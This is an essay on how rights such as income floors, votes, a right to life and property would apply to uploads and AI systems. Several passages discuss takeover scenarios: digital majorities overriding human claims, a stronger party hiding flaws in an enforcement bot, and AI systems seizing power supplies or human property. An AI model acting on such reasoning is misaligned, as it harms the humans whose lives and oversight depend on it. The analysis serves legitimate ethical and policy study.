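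The reading group found other problems. The scheme's author had assumed that a unit short of money would sometimes delete a member, or perhaps merge that member's memories into another copy. Someone in the group objected that people who can kill you without penalty can presumably abuse you too. The author then proposed something like child protection services, and a way for members who had changed enough to leave and form their own units. Because every departure creates a new claimant, he also wanted an annual quota of departures tied to economic growth. Applicants who missed the quota could stay where they were, or wait with their minds slowed down or switched off. The scheme thus becomes a birth quota again, but one that applies to people who already exist.

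### Putting existing humans first

A simpler rule would guarantee the income only to humans alive at some date and perhaps to a limited number of descendants. This abandons the claim that the state does not rank persons by how they came into existence. One argument for the rule is that states already treat their own citizens more generously than poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom also consider the arguments that people may favour members of their own community and that humans may claim more while they have more power.

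None of these arguments separates humans from digital minds very well. A digital colleague you have worked with for ten years belongs to your community more than a stranger on another continent does. The appeal to power favours humans only as long as they have power. Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether the privilege would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They allow that minds very unlike ours may deserve different treatment, but an emulation of a human would have a mind similar to ours.

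Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001) may offer better support with its principle that the interests of existing persons should guide the creation of new ones, and that we should not create beings we expect to harm those interests. This is a good reason to limit copying beforehand, but a much weaker reason to let a copy starve once it exists.

The state might also guarantee different things to different people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues there is a case for giving digital people mainly negative rights, such as rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans who injure them. Enforcing a rule against fraud costs much less per person than providing an income, so the rule is easier to sustain when people can be copied. But a digital mind exists only while someone pays for its electricity, so even a right not to be switched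 off would require someone to keep paying. The paper also warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over, by giving them more legitimate power.

### Minds designed to agree

Creators could also design digital minds to be happy for humans to keep a privileged income, and then perhaps nobody would complain. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between this and genetically engineering children to be obedient, which we would probably object to. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default to leave alone. And a digital mind could perhaps be designed without the conflict an engineered child might feel between the implanted wish and its other wishes.

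Bostrom and Shulman (2023) are more wary of consent, which they say is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it or when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". They would avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

Designed agreement might not last, either. Hanson expects competition to favour whichever uploads get the best long-term return from making more copies of themselves. Minds content with their share could soon be a tiny minority if somebody released a version that wanted more and copied itself faster. Preventing that would again require control over who may create minds, so designed agreement could supplement a quota but not replace it.

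### One person, one vote

Copying undermines equal votes in the same way, except that economic growth does not help. Vote shares always add up to 100%, so one person's share can grow only if others' shrink. If a faction with 1% of the electorate doubles every month and nobody else copies, it has a majority in less than seven months. English landowners also manufactured voters, but far more slowly.

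People outvoted by digital minds could also lose their income floor. Shulman and Bostrom note that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a digital supermajority to control transfer payments and the system of property rights. In a 2023 paper, they conclude that a society able to manufacture dependable supporters for any cause would have to either change one person, one vote or control who may create minds.

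A bond would not stop people from copying themselves to win elections, because a copy with an ample private income still has a vote. A waiting period of 18 years, like the one for children, would only postpone the takeover. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. That is reasonable for copies made last week to win an election, but much less so after fifty years, when the copies may have different jobs, friends and politics and a million of them may still share one vote.

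Counting the voters might be impossible. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is any clear answer to how many persons make up a system that copies itself and merges at will. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists a similar difficulty, because many instances of one program may run in parallel.

Denying digital minds the vote would avoid the question of how to count their votes, but it would seriously wrong them if they are persons. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She has no say in the laws and economic rules she must live under, and her makers do not let her form political opinions in case she annoys their customers.

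Schwitzgebel considers a compromise in which an AI system that we think has a 15% chance of being a person would get 15% of a vote. He finds this unsatisfactory because it would make such systems second-class citizens if they are persons, and could still wreak havoc if they are not. If the number of AI systems doubled every month, the reduced vote would also delay a digital majority by less than three months.

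Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that artificial persons would have valid claims on society, but not simply the same rights as humans. They want a new political philosophy for a society with very different kinds of person. They may be right, but their conclusion leaves open how many votes a million copies should have.

### One part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom propose a way to divide resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian who wants to maximise well-being should find the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because a civilisation of digital minds would be astronomically rich. Before anyone knows who will prevail, both sides have reason to accept the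 split rather than risk getting nothing.

How much humans would get from this bargain depends heavily on growth. If output rose a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times what the world produces today. If output rose only 190-fold, as in the example of 30% growth for 20 years, the humans' share would be less than 2% of present output. Their average income would drop from $80,000 to about $1,500, even if their number stayed the same. So a 0.01% share would be terrible for humans early in the transition, even if it might become generous later.

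According to the forum post, the 90% figure needs more support, even for a very rich future. The figure presumably rests on the idea that extra resources do people less and less good, but the post cites Bostrom's earlier suggestion that advanced technology might give humans new and expensive ways to live much better. In 2023, Bostrom and Shulman offered several other minimums. One gives every person a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or 0.0008% in total for 8 billion people. Another has present humanity control a significant fraction, such as 10%, which is more than 10,000 times as much.

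If humans uploaded and copied themselves freely, each person's part of the humans' 0.01% would also shrink, just as the basic income did. A fixed share protects digital minds from human population growth, but humans would still need a rule among themselves.

The bargain is harder to keep than to make. Once the digital side knew it had won, it would no longer face the uncertainty that had made compromise attractive. The humans' share would be a tiny fraction of all resources but enormous in absolute terms. If 99.99% of resources supported a quadrillion digital minds, the remaining 0.01% could support another 100 billion. A utilitarian digital mind could argue, with no ill will towards humans, that those additional lives mattered more.

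Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. Another possibility is a treaty bot, their later paper's term for an AI system built to enforce an agreement. Two parties who distrust each other could build one together, but the more capable party might hide a flaw that the other could not detect. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable one could inspect it. That fails if the less capable party, probably the humans, cannot build a good enough bot.

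Hanson puts more trust in ordinary integration. He observes that short people do not massacre tall people, partly because they have tall friends and would have to worry about who would be next. He therefore wants uploads to live, work, lend and trade under the same institutions as everyone else, and warns against segregating them or taxing them especially heavily. His argument is a good reason to avoid making enemies of digital minds while humans still have a choice. It is less reassuring about a settlement that sets humans apart as a small group with a special claim on everyone else's output, because digital minds could abolish that claim without putting their own property at risk.

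## Bodily rights when a person is no longer one body

Copying puts less strain on bodily rights than on an income floor, because extending bodily rights to each new copy costs little. But nobody has decided what would count as killing an upload, or even touching one.

A human body does four jobs at once, and an upload's hardware and data might do them separately:

| Job | What does it for a human | What might do it for an upload |
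| --- | --- | --- |
| Seat of experience | The living brain and body | The computation, while it runs |
| Boundary others may not cross | Mostly the skin | Control over the stored data and the machine |
| Marker of one person | One body | Nothing obvious, since several copies can run at once |
| Thing whose end is death | The body | The running process, or perhaps the last surviving copy |

The principles in *Human Dignity* depend on one body continuing to serve all these functions. They include no explicit right to life, perhaps because killing a human nearly always means doing something to the body, which the clause on the body already forbids. An upload would have to rely on the clause against altering a mind, and lawyers could dispute whether deleting all of someone's memories counts as altering that person's mind.

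### How doctors split the concept of death

Doctors have already had to divide one bodily concept, death, into separate criteria. Before mechanical ventilation, a person's heart, breathing and brain all stopped within minutes, so it hardly mattered which defined death. Courts went by the heart and lungs. Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) describes a 1958 Arkansas case in which a husband died at the scene of a car crash and his wife died in hospital 17 days later without waking. A petitioner argued that both had died in the crash. The court remarked that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead" and dismissed the petition.

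The Harvard committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Ventilators were keeping hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, which burdened families and filled hospital beds. The old criteria also caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. To be declared dead under the new tests, a patient had to show no response to pain, no reflexes and no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator, and doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. The committee told doctors to declare death before switching off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be switching it off on someone who was still legally alive under the law at the time.

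The committee expected to need no new statutes, but legislatures passed them. Most American states adopted the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, which counts people as dead once they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain". Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, reports that up to half of patients diagnosed as brain-dead still release some hormones from the hypothalamus, so they do not strictly meet the statute's wording. Britain requires loss of function only in the brainstem. Some academics would require only the permanent loss of consciousness and cognition, but legislatures everywhere have rejected that criterion because it would count people in long-standing vegetative states as dead.

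A commission began revising the act in 2021. According to Scientific American, it paused indefinitely in the fall of 2023 because views about death varied so much that it doubted many states would adopt a new version. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, traces the disagreement to evidence that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death, contrary to the act's original rationale.

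The law has worked for more than forty years without agreement on what death is, partly because doctors can still determine most deaths by the heart and lungs. That record should encourage anyone drafting rights for uploads, though with uploads almost every death could be a hard case. The Harvard committee's reasons are also a warning, because both were partly about what other people needed from the patient. Anyone who wants an upload's hardware will have a similar interest in calling a stopped upload dead. The committee advised that doctors who declare a death should have no part in transplanting the organs, and a similar rule could stop people from inheriting the machines of uploads they had declared dead.

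### Deletion an hour after a backup

Suppose someone deletes an upload an hour after it made a backup, and a technician starts the backup the next day. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person. Even if we assume that the deleted upload and the restored one are both conscious, that doesn't tell us whether anyone has died.

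Much depends on what matters in survival. On identity views, people have a special reason to care about a future person only if they will be that person. On continuity views, it is enough for the future person to inherit their memories, intentions and character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* lists Sosa and Merricks as defenders of the view that identity matters, and Parfit and Martin as opponents.

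If continuity is what matters, the upload loses an hour in the deletion, much as a person might lose an evening's memories to a drug. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, who studies the ethics of emulation, says emulations can have "partial deaths" that seem less bad than ordinary ones. Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI person who dies parachuting and is restored from a five-month-old backup. Restoring her from a backup made when she was five years old would be much more like replacing her with somebody else.

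Supporters of identity views disagree about this case because they disagree about what identity consists in. If it consists in psychological continuity, the restored upload is the same person after a gap. If an upload lasts only as long as one particular running process, the deletion killed it and the technician created a new person. Animalists, who think that each human person is an organism, would deny that the upload was ever the human whose brain it copied, though they can accept that it is a person.

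A right to life could forbid the deletion on any of these views, but it would also need to cover the backup, which is useless if nobody protects or runs it. Schwitzgebel thinks that someone who secretly deletes a person's backup wrongs that person even if the backup is never needed, but he isn't sure whether the wrong is more like assault or reckless endangerment. He also imagines firefighters who can save either two humans or two AI persons whose backups are seven months old. They should probably save the humans, but always doing so would privilege people who can't be replaced.

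Backups could also be abused. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post points out that if restored people were not liable for what they did after their last backup, someone could save a copy, commit a crime and then revert to the copy.

But bodily rights must protect more than continuity. Suppose someone torments an upload for an hour and then restores it from a backup. The upload is exactly as it was before and remembers none of it, but it was still in pain for an hour. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. If so, a torturer who repeated the hour a thousand times would cause a thousand hours of pain, even though the victim would remember none of it. A ban on torture therefore has to protect any mind that is running, even if a backup exists.

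### One person divided into two

Derek Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* contains the best-known argument against the importance of identity. Some people have lost the use of half their brain and survived with little psychological change. Parfit supposes that either half of someone's brain could support ordinary mental life. If surgeons destroyed one half and transplanted the other into a body just like the old one, the patient would survive. If they transplanted both halves into separate bodies, two people would wake up, each with the patient's memories and character.

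They can't both be the patient, because they are two people and the patient was one. Neither is a better candidate than the other, so neither is the patient. But the patient's relation to each of them is the same as in the single transplant, which the patient survived. Parfit concludes that nothing worth wanting is missing, so identity cannot be what matters. He compares the patient to parents who believe that every child needs a twin and then have triplets. The children lack twins only because each has two siblings.

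In *The unimportance of being any future person*, Gustafsson (2017) argues that this reasoning does not refute the claim Parfit meant it to refute, and develops a version that does.

The argument matters for the right to life because many philosophers accept a "non-branching" account of identity, on which a person survives only if there is a single continuer. If identity is also what matters, surgeons who transplant both halves of a patient's brain kill the patient, and could save the patient by destroying one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if copying a brain's state counts as psychological continuity, making a copy kills the original even if the procedure does the original no physical harm. If the right to life were based on these views, every running copy would be evidence of a homicide.

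The philosopher David Lewis avoided this result by holding that two people share the body before the division and separate afterwards. On this view, the number of people alive today depends partly on which operations take place next year, so an accurate electoral register would be very hard to keep.

Parfit's view gives the law a more usable answer. Voluntary division is about as good as ordinary survival, but dividing someone without consent violates their bodily integrity. It is less clear what protects the two people afterwards, because if someone kills one of them a minute after they wake, the other can still carry on almost everything the patient cared about.

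Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, accept something like this for artificial minds. They argue that if welfare depends on goals and desires, two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so the harm of deleting one grows only as the copies diverge. They allow two exceptions. A copy may be committed to its own particular continuation, and each copy may count separately if welfare depends on experience. These exceptions are large, since most people who woke up in either bed would very much want to go on living. The law should therefore give both a full right to life from the moment they wake.

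### A copy made for one afternoon

An uploaded accountant with a tax deadline makes a copy that is meant to work for an afternoon and then end. The accountant agreed to this beforehand, and the copy remembers agreeing.

Suppose a person agrees, before being copied, that the copy will be deleted at the end of the afternoon. If the copy is a new person, as some identity views imply, the agreement is invalid, because one person cannot consent to another's death. If continuity matters instead, the agreement carries over to the copy, as people's earlier promises carry over to their later selves. But patients can normally withdraw consent to an operation before it starts, and few legal systems would enforce a promise to be killed if the person had changed their mind. Both views therefore support asking the copy again before deleting it.

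If the copy still agrees, supporters of continuity can compare its ending to a procedure under a sedative that leaves patients awake but unable to remember it. Someone who thinks identity matters may instead see a complete life that lasted four hours. If the copy refuses, the accountant has created a new claimant, whom somebody has to keep running or at least store.

Asking the copy for consent offers little protection if the accountant has edited it to say yes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests minimum standards for the kinds of mind that anyone may create. For example, sentient digital minds might have to be able to express their interests freely, refuse tasks for good reasons, and show that they want to leave their circumstances. Such standards would help protect the copy from the accountant. The paper also suggests banning attempts to simulate living people without their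 consent, which would protect the accountant from unauthorised copying.

### Editing a mind that is not running

A stored upload feels nothing and has no activity to interrupt. The company that stores it could remove its memories of an argument over fees, along with its dislike of the company, and the upload would wake up satisfied with the company.

This resembles a surgeon removing a mole from a sedated patient without asking, except that the edit also removes the person's wish to complain. On an identity view, the company has injured someone who still exists. On a continuity view, the injury comes closer to killing as the edit gets larger, because less of the earlier person survives. Yoshizawa and Kanai argue that deleting a lasting commitment may frustrate an interest even if the later mind is content, so that mind's contentment cannot settle whether the edit was acceptable.

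Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it. That would probably catch the storage company, if someone else held the earlier state. But the earlier state has to run to judge the change, so there would be two versions of the customer, and whoever ended the earlier one afterwards would face the same problem as the accountant.

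Storing uploads also revives a dispute about whether the death statute requires functions to have stopped irreversibly or only permanently. Bernat explains that a function has stopped irreversibly if nobody can restart it, and permanently if it will not restart itself and nobody will try to restart it. The executive director of the commission behind the act told him that its drafters had used the words interchangeably. A stored upload that nobody will ever pay to run has stopped permanently but not irreversibly. It is therefore dead if permanence is enough, even though someone could still restart it, but alive if death requires irreversibility, even though it may never think again.

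Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, propose that AI persons would have a right to continuity of existence, including protection from permanent deletion. They argue that a pause which preserves the system's weights and state doesn't infringe this right. It restricts only liberty, as the law routinely does for public safety, for example in quarantine. Their proposal includes periodic or continual review of whether the system is still dangerous. This review is essential because without it an upload could be paused forever, which would respect its right to exist but leave it no better off than if it were dead. BioEdge suggests that emulations might demand a right to be run from time to time. Such a right would rule out an endless pause, although somebody would have to pay for the computing.

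### Thirty days that last 82 years

A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would experience a routine 30-day detention as about 82 years, which is close to a life sentence.

Counting the 30 days in subjective time would release the prisoner after 43 minutes. That might be enough for a punishment meant to make the offender experience a month of confinement. It would be useless for holding a suspect while detectives interviewed witnesses, because they would still be working at ordinary human speed.

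The prison could instead slow the prisoner to human speed, so that 30 days felt like 30 days, or suspend the prisoner. Alexander and Simon point out that human detainees at least experience their detention and lose that part of their lives, so suspension has no exact human equivalent. A suspended prisoner would lose no experience but could still lose a great deal, because friends who also ran at 1,000 times human speed would live through 82 years during those 30 days.

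So no single number of days can replace the old limit. A drafter could cap both the time the prisoner experiences and the time that passes for the prisoner's community, and forbid officials to change the prisoner's speed without consent or a court order. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has raised a related question about "time-rate rights", namely whether an emulation has a right to live in real time.

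Views about identity also affect how long a prison sentence can justifiably last. On an identity view, the prisoner in year 80 is still the offender, but on a continuity view, so little of the offender's memory and character may remain that the case for continuing the punishment is much weaker.

### Health without a normal human

Enhancement creates a different problem, because some bodily rights depend on what is normal for a human. The philosopher Norman Daniels argued in *Just Health Care* (1985) that medical care matters because it keeps people close to normal functioning for the species, which protects their fair share of their society's opportunities. This conveniently limits a health floor to treating disease, not improving on normal health.

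The limit is already awkward. In a well-known example, two boys will grow to about five feet three inches without treatment. One lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour, and the other has very short parents. Only the boy with the tumour has a disease, but both would face the same disadvantages.

Suppose nine in ten people later take a treatment that keeps them healthy until they are 300. If "normal" means normal for humans in 2026, someone who can't afford the treatment and dies at 85 has no claim to it. If it means normal for the population at the time, dying at 85 counts as a disease. The second definition raises the floor as enhancements spread, but each popular enhancement adds to the cost, and people who refuse the treatment on principle count as sick. Daniels's concern with opportunity favours moving the baseline, at least when ordinary jobs and relationships start to require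 the enhancement.

Uploads have no species norm. The health principle in *Human Dignity* doesn't depend on one, because it guarantees medical care and technologies that relieve preventable suffering. More suffering will become preventable as medicine improves, but the principle doesn't entitle anyone to an enhancement that relieves no suffering, even if they need it to find work. The guarantee could also be expensive. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's warning that if we may not switch off a sick emulation, we might end up with many emulation "patients" that use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

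### The freedom to change and the pressure to change

In a 2001 paper, Sandberg defended "morphological freedom", the right to modify one's own body. This right protects both people who want to change themselves and people who want to stay as they are. It is a negative right, so nobody has to pay for anyone else's modifications. The last principle in *Human Dignity* is similar, but it gives the choice to communities as well as individuals. Cotton-Barratt notices that the two can conflict. He supposes that some choices will be incompatible with staying in some communities, and he is not entirely comfortable with this.

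Competition can make such a right much less useful. Suppose an implant lets lawyers read contracts ten times faster but carries a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing severe depression, or about 4% over a 40-year career. Once most lawyers have the implant, firms stop hiring those without it. Every lawyer who has it consented to the operation, and clients get cheaper contracts. But the implant no longer gives these lawyers an advantage over most of their competitors, and they all still bear the risk of depression.

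A law against discriminating in favour of enhanced applicants would help, but it would be hard to defend if an implant steadied surgeons' hands and saved patients' lives. Bostrom and Shulman expect pressure from employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family, and worry especially about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to a faction. An implant that made people loyal might also make them unwilling to remove it. They suggest safeguards that include stricter standards of consent and restrictions on some kinds of mental modification. Those restrictions would limit morphological freedom, but they are easiest to justify for changes that remove the wish to reverse them, because such changes take the same freedom from the person's later self.

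### Whether the enhanced would outrank everyone else

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights depend on an essence that all humans share beneath their differences, which he called Factor X. He feared that altering human nature would destroy this basis for equality. In a later essay he wrote that "the first victim of transhumanism might be equality", because enhanced people might claim greater rights than those left behind.

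In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan defended the view that moral status has a threshold. On this view, anyone with the capacities that make someone a person has full status, and enhancing those capacities further would not raise it. This fits the common belief that a genius has no stronger right to life than anybody else.

Shelly Kagan argued in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) that beings with greater psychological capacities have higher moral status. On this view, people outrank mice, and some superior being might outrank people. To avoid ranking humans by intelligence, Kagan suggested that in practice we should recognise only a few broad levels. Small differences in ability would then not affect a person's status, but radical enhancement might produce differences large enough to justify a new level.

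Bostrom and Shulman report that Kagan also thinks a baby's potential raises its status, and they suggest that the potential to become a supermind could raise status even more. They think potential depends on how likely the outcome is in the real world, as well as on whether it is technically feasible. If the same reasoning applied to human enhancement, a child whose parents could afford it might have higher moral status than a child whose parents could not. That is a good reason to doubt that potential should count in this way.

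The threshold view is also suspect because it places the last important line just below ordinary humans, and the humans who drew that line benefit from it. Even if the view is right, equal status does not guarantee equal rights. Buchanan pointed out that some rights depend on competence, which is why children cannot sign contracts. If enhanced people made finance and law too complicated for anyone else to follow, they might treat unenhanced adults like children while sincerely calling them equals.

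Findings of incompetence are probably a more urgent threat to minimum bodily rights than a higher rank for enhanced people. Such a finding could let officials override a person's refusal of treatment, which the consent requirement is supposed to prevent. The higher rank would not by itself lower anyone else's, and it would matter mainly when treatment was scarce, such as when a hospital had one dose for two patients.

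### Which protections have a successor

The ban on torture transfers to uploads most easily, because it protects experience and does not depend on whether the victim is the same person over time. Applying it still requires a way to tell which programs are conscious. The rule against altering people without consent also transfers, if the law treats an upload's stored data and the machine that runs it as the upload's body.

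The right to life becomes several rights, including protection from deletion, protection for backups, and a chance to be restarted after being paused. The original can consent to being copied, but only the copy can consent to being ended. The limit on detention becomes separate limits on how much time the detainee experiences, how much time passes outside, and how much the speed of the detainee's mind can be changed.

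There is no agreed replacement for normal functioning as the measure of health, or for the body as the marker of one person. Without the body as a marker, it is unclear how long a copy must run before deleting it counts as killing someone. Legislators could set a threshold, as the Harvard committee on brain death did when it required a second examination after 24 hours. But if they chose one day, employers could delete every copy after 23 hours, and a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would by then have lived for more than two and a half years.

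## Property and privacy when minds can be stored and read

Current law would treat an upload's file and the machine that runs it as property, so someone other than the upload could own them. Anyone who got hold of the file could also try to read it. Property and privacy rights now mostly protect a person's belongings and secrets, but for an upload they would have to protect the person. Courts have already had to rework both rights to fit new technology.

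### How landowners lost the sky

Under an old common-law maxim, landowners also owned the air above their land, with no upper limit. This caused no problems until people could fly. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the Air Commerce Act of 1926 declared the air free, and that regulators claimed everything above 500 feet as public domain.

Thomas and Tina Causby kept chickens in Greensboro, North Carolina, near an airport that the US government leased in 1942. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *United States v. Causby*, planes often flew less than 100 feet from the house, and the noise killed many chickens and kept the Causbys awake. They sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The government replied that it had not physically invaded their land.

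In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled for the Causbys by five votes to two, but it rejected the maxim that landowners own the whole column of air above their land. The court wrote that this doctrine "has no place in the modern world" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw), since it would make an airline commit thousands of trespasses on every flight across the country. It held that landowners own at least as much of the air as they can occupy or use with the land. Flights low and frequent enough to spoil a farm therefore take some of the farmer's property.

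The court ended the Causbys' claim to the upper air, which had become obstructive, without weakening their right to the air they needed. The case was unusually easy because nobody had been using the air at 10,000 feet, and it would be much harder to cut back property that people live on.

### What abundance leaves scarce

Hume argued that property is pointless when goods are plentiful. This would be true of bicycles if machines could make them for a few cents. It isn't true of land in a particular place, because nobody can make more of it, or of energy and computing if copying minds keeps them scarce. Property could even become more important for land and electricity.

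A secure title to land might not guarantee its owner a home. Suppose a house stands on a plot worth $200,000, and the government taxes land at 5% of its value, or $10,000 a year. If a data centre company would pay $20 million for the plot, the tax rises to $1 million a year. The owner can sell and become rich, but can't afford to stay. Nobody has confiscated the land, and the tax may be a sensible way to share the gains from scarce land. A drafter who wanted people to be able to keep their homes would have to guarantee that separately.

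### When wages no longer matter much

Suppose two neighbours each earn $80,000 a year in wages. One owns shares worth $1 million, the other owns shares worth $10,000, and both get a 5% return. Their total incomes are $130,000 and $80,500. If their wages disappear and nothing else changes, their incomes fall to $50,000 and $500. The richer neighbour's income goes from about 1.6 times the other's to 100 times.

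In Restrepo's model, wages would not fall to zero, but they could become tiny compared with income from capital. The richer neighbour would then depend entirely on the right to property, which is the best argument for making it secure. For the poorer neighbour, the same right would make the gap permanent. If both reinvested the same fraction of their income at the same return, the ratio would stay at 100, and working more would not narrow it. Much would depend on lucky timing. A 60-year-old with a pension fund would enter the new economy as an owner, while a 22-year-old with student debt would not.

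These two arguments conflict only if the floor protects all holdings equally. A law could strictly protect enough property to live on and leave everything above that to ordinary taxation. United States bankruptcy law works roughly like this, letting debtors keep some of the value of their homes and most retirement savings. The protected amount would need to grow with average wealth, or it would erode as the $2,000 savings limit in Supplemental Security Income has. Protecting property would not help the neighbour with $10,000, who would still need an income floor.

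### The trillionaire and the wedding ring

The property clause in *Human Dignity* is meant to protect only possessions that form "an extension of self". Cotton-Barratt is confident that it covers clothes, and assumes the drafters did not mean it to shield a trillionaire's whole fortune from tax.

*Property and Personhood* (1982), by the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, offers a way to apply such a clause. Insurance money can make up for a ring stolen from a jeweller, but not for a wedding ring stolen from a loving wearer. Radin called the wearer's ring personal property and the jeweller's fungible, and thought that personal property deserved stronger protection. A trillionaire's shares are mostly fungible, because money would replace them. On this reading, the clause protects the trillionaire's wedding ring and perhaps a house, but leaves nearly everything else open to tax.

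The trillionaire could reply, first, that the clause lists "digital assets" among its examples, and most shares now exist only as electronic records. Second, a founder who has spent 40 years building a company may sincerely feel that it is an extension of the self, more than any ring is. If the test is how the owner feels, the richest people could claim protection for their largest holdings.

Radin's reading would also leave out savings that people live on. A retired nurse's index fund is as fungible as the trillionaire's shares, so the clause would protect her photograph albums, which have irreplaceable sentimental value, but not her income. That may be reasonable while people can earn wages and rebuild their savings. Once labour no longer pays, the fund is irreplaceable too, and it is the possession she most needs to keep.

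### Property rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that human-level AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries. Their argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't require showing that the systems are conscious. They start with a game in which humans and AIs can either attack or ignore each other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

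A promise of peace would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each completed exchange earns each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. These bargains require property rights, because an AI gains nothing from a bargain if anyone can seize its earnings. They also require the right to sue, because an offer from someone who can destroy you without penalty is closer to a threat.

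Salib and Goldstein describe the numbers as schematic. They leave out discounting, which means counting future gains for less than present ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is small. If each side discounts by a fraction d per exchange, endless trade is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, that is about 20% a year. A patient AI would discount much less than that, but one that expected its makers to replace it within months might discount more. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even with the rights in place, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

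The argument depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems eventually to beat humans at every task, but think the two could still trade. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that time is worth $500, so she saves money by paying an accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might hire humans to maintain its servers because human labor doesn't require chips.

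They admit that this fails if the AI is short of energy rather than chips, because humans also use energy, and less efficiently. The AI would then do better to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". So whether human property would be safe depends partly on whether chips or electricity run short first, which no drafter can settle.

In episode *48* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize imagines humans living entirely on rents and dividends, and does not assume that AIs will want to hire anyone. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth roughly a trillion dollars. They don't, he argues, partly because each would worry about being next. AI systems that own property would have the same worry about seizing human property, since each model could expect a better one to make it obsolete.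 The line "first they came for the humans" begins the AI systems' reasoning in Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objects that property is useful because it encourages people to work and invest, and that this gives no reason to extend it to humans who produce nothing. He says AI systems could protect the property of those who still do useful work but not of those who never will again. Assadi answers that every system that expects to become obsolete would fear losing its own property under that rule. Filan suspects that engineers could keep upgrading AIs in ways that don't work on humans, which would give the AIs less to fear. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest if AI systems become obsolete and keep their savings afterward.

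Humans could also lose their share of wealth without any theft. A reader of an online summary of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asks whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. If humans begin with 99% of all wealth and AI systems with 1%, and human wealth grows by 5% a year while AI wealth grows by 10%, the AIs own half after about 99 years. By then, humans are more than 100 times richer than they were at the start. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the phrase "peaceful human disempowerment" for this kind of decline, in which humans lose relative wealth and influence but not their lives or rights. People who mainly wanted medicine and comfort might be delighted with it, but those who wanted land that AI systems also wanted could no longer afford it.

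Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* accepts that AI systems might end up consuming half of all resources, but argues that free workers make an economy grow faster than forced ones, so total output would eventually be more than double what it would have been without the rights. If the rights raised growth from 4% to 5% a year, that would take about 72 years. To deal with inequality, the essay proposes taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs hold them. A property floor that protected every holding in full would rule out such a tax, so humans who entrenched such a floor to protect themselves would also shield AIs' fortunes from tax.

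### Who owns a mind file

Courts have had to decide who owns parts and records of a person. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that a leukaemia patient did not own cells that his doctors had taken from his spleen and turned into a commercial product, although he could sue them for hiding their plans. When the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a nonprofit led by its co-founder bought the business, including genetic data from millions of customers, for $305 million. If a company that stored uploads went bankrupt under similar rules, its customers' uploaded minds could be sold to repay its creditors.

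Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested a more protective approach in a separate opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court case about phone-location records on Google's servers. He argued that the records were the user's personal property because the user could edit, export and delete them and Google had promised to keep others out. People can likewise leave a car with a valet and still own it. Gorsuch also cited a Virginia law under which copying someone's data without permission can be a crime. This matters for uploads because a thief who copies a mind file leaves the original in place.

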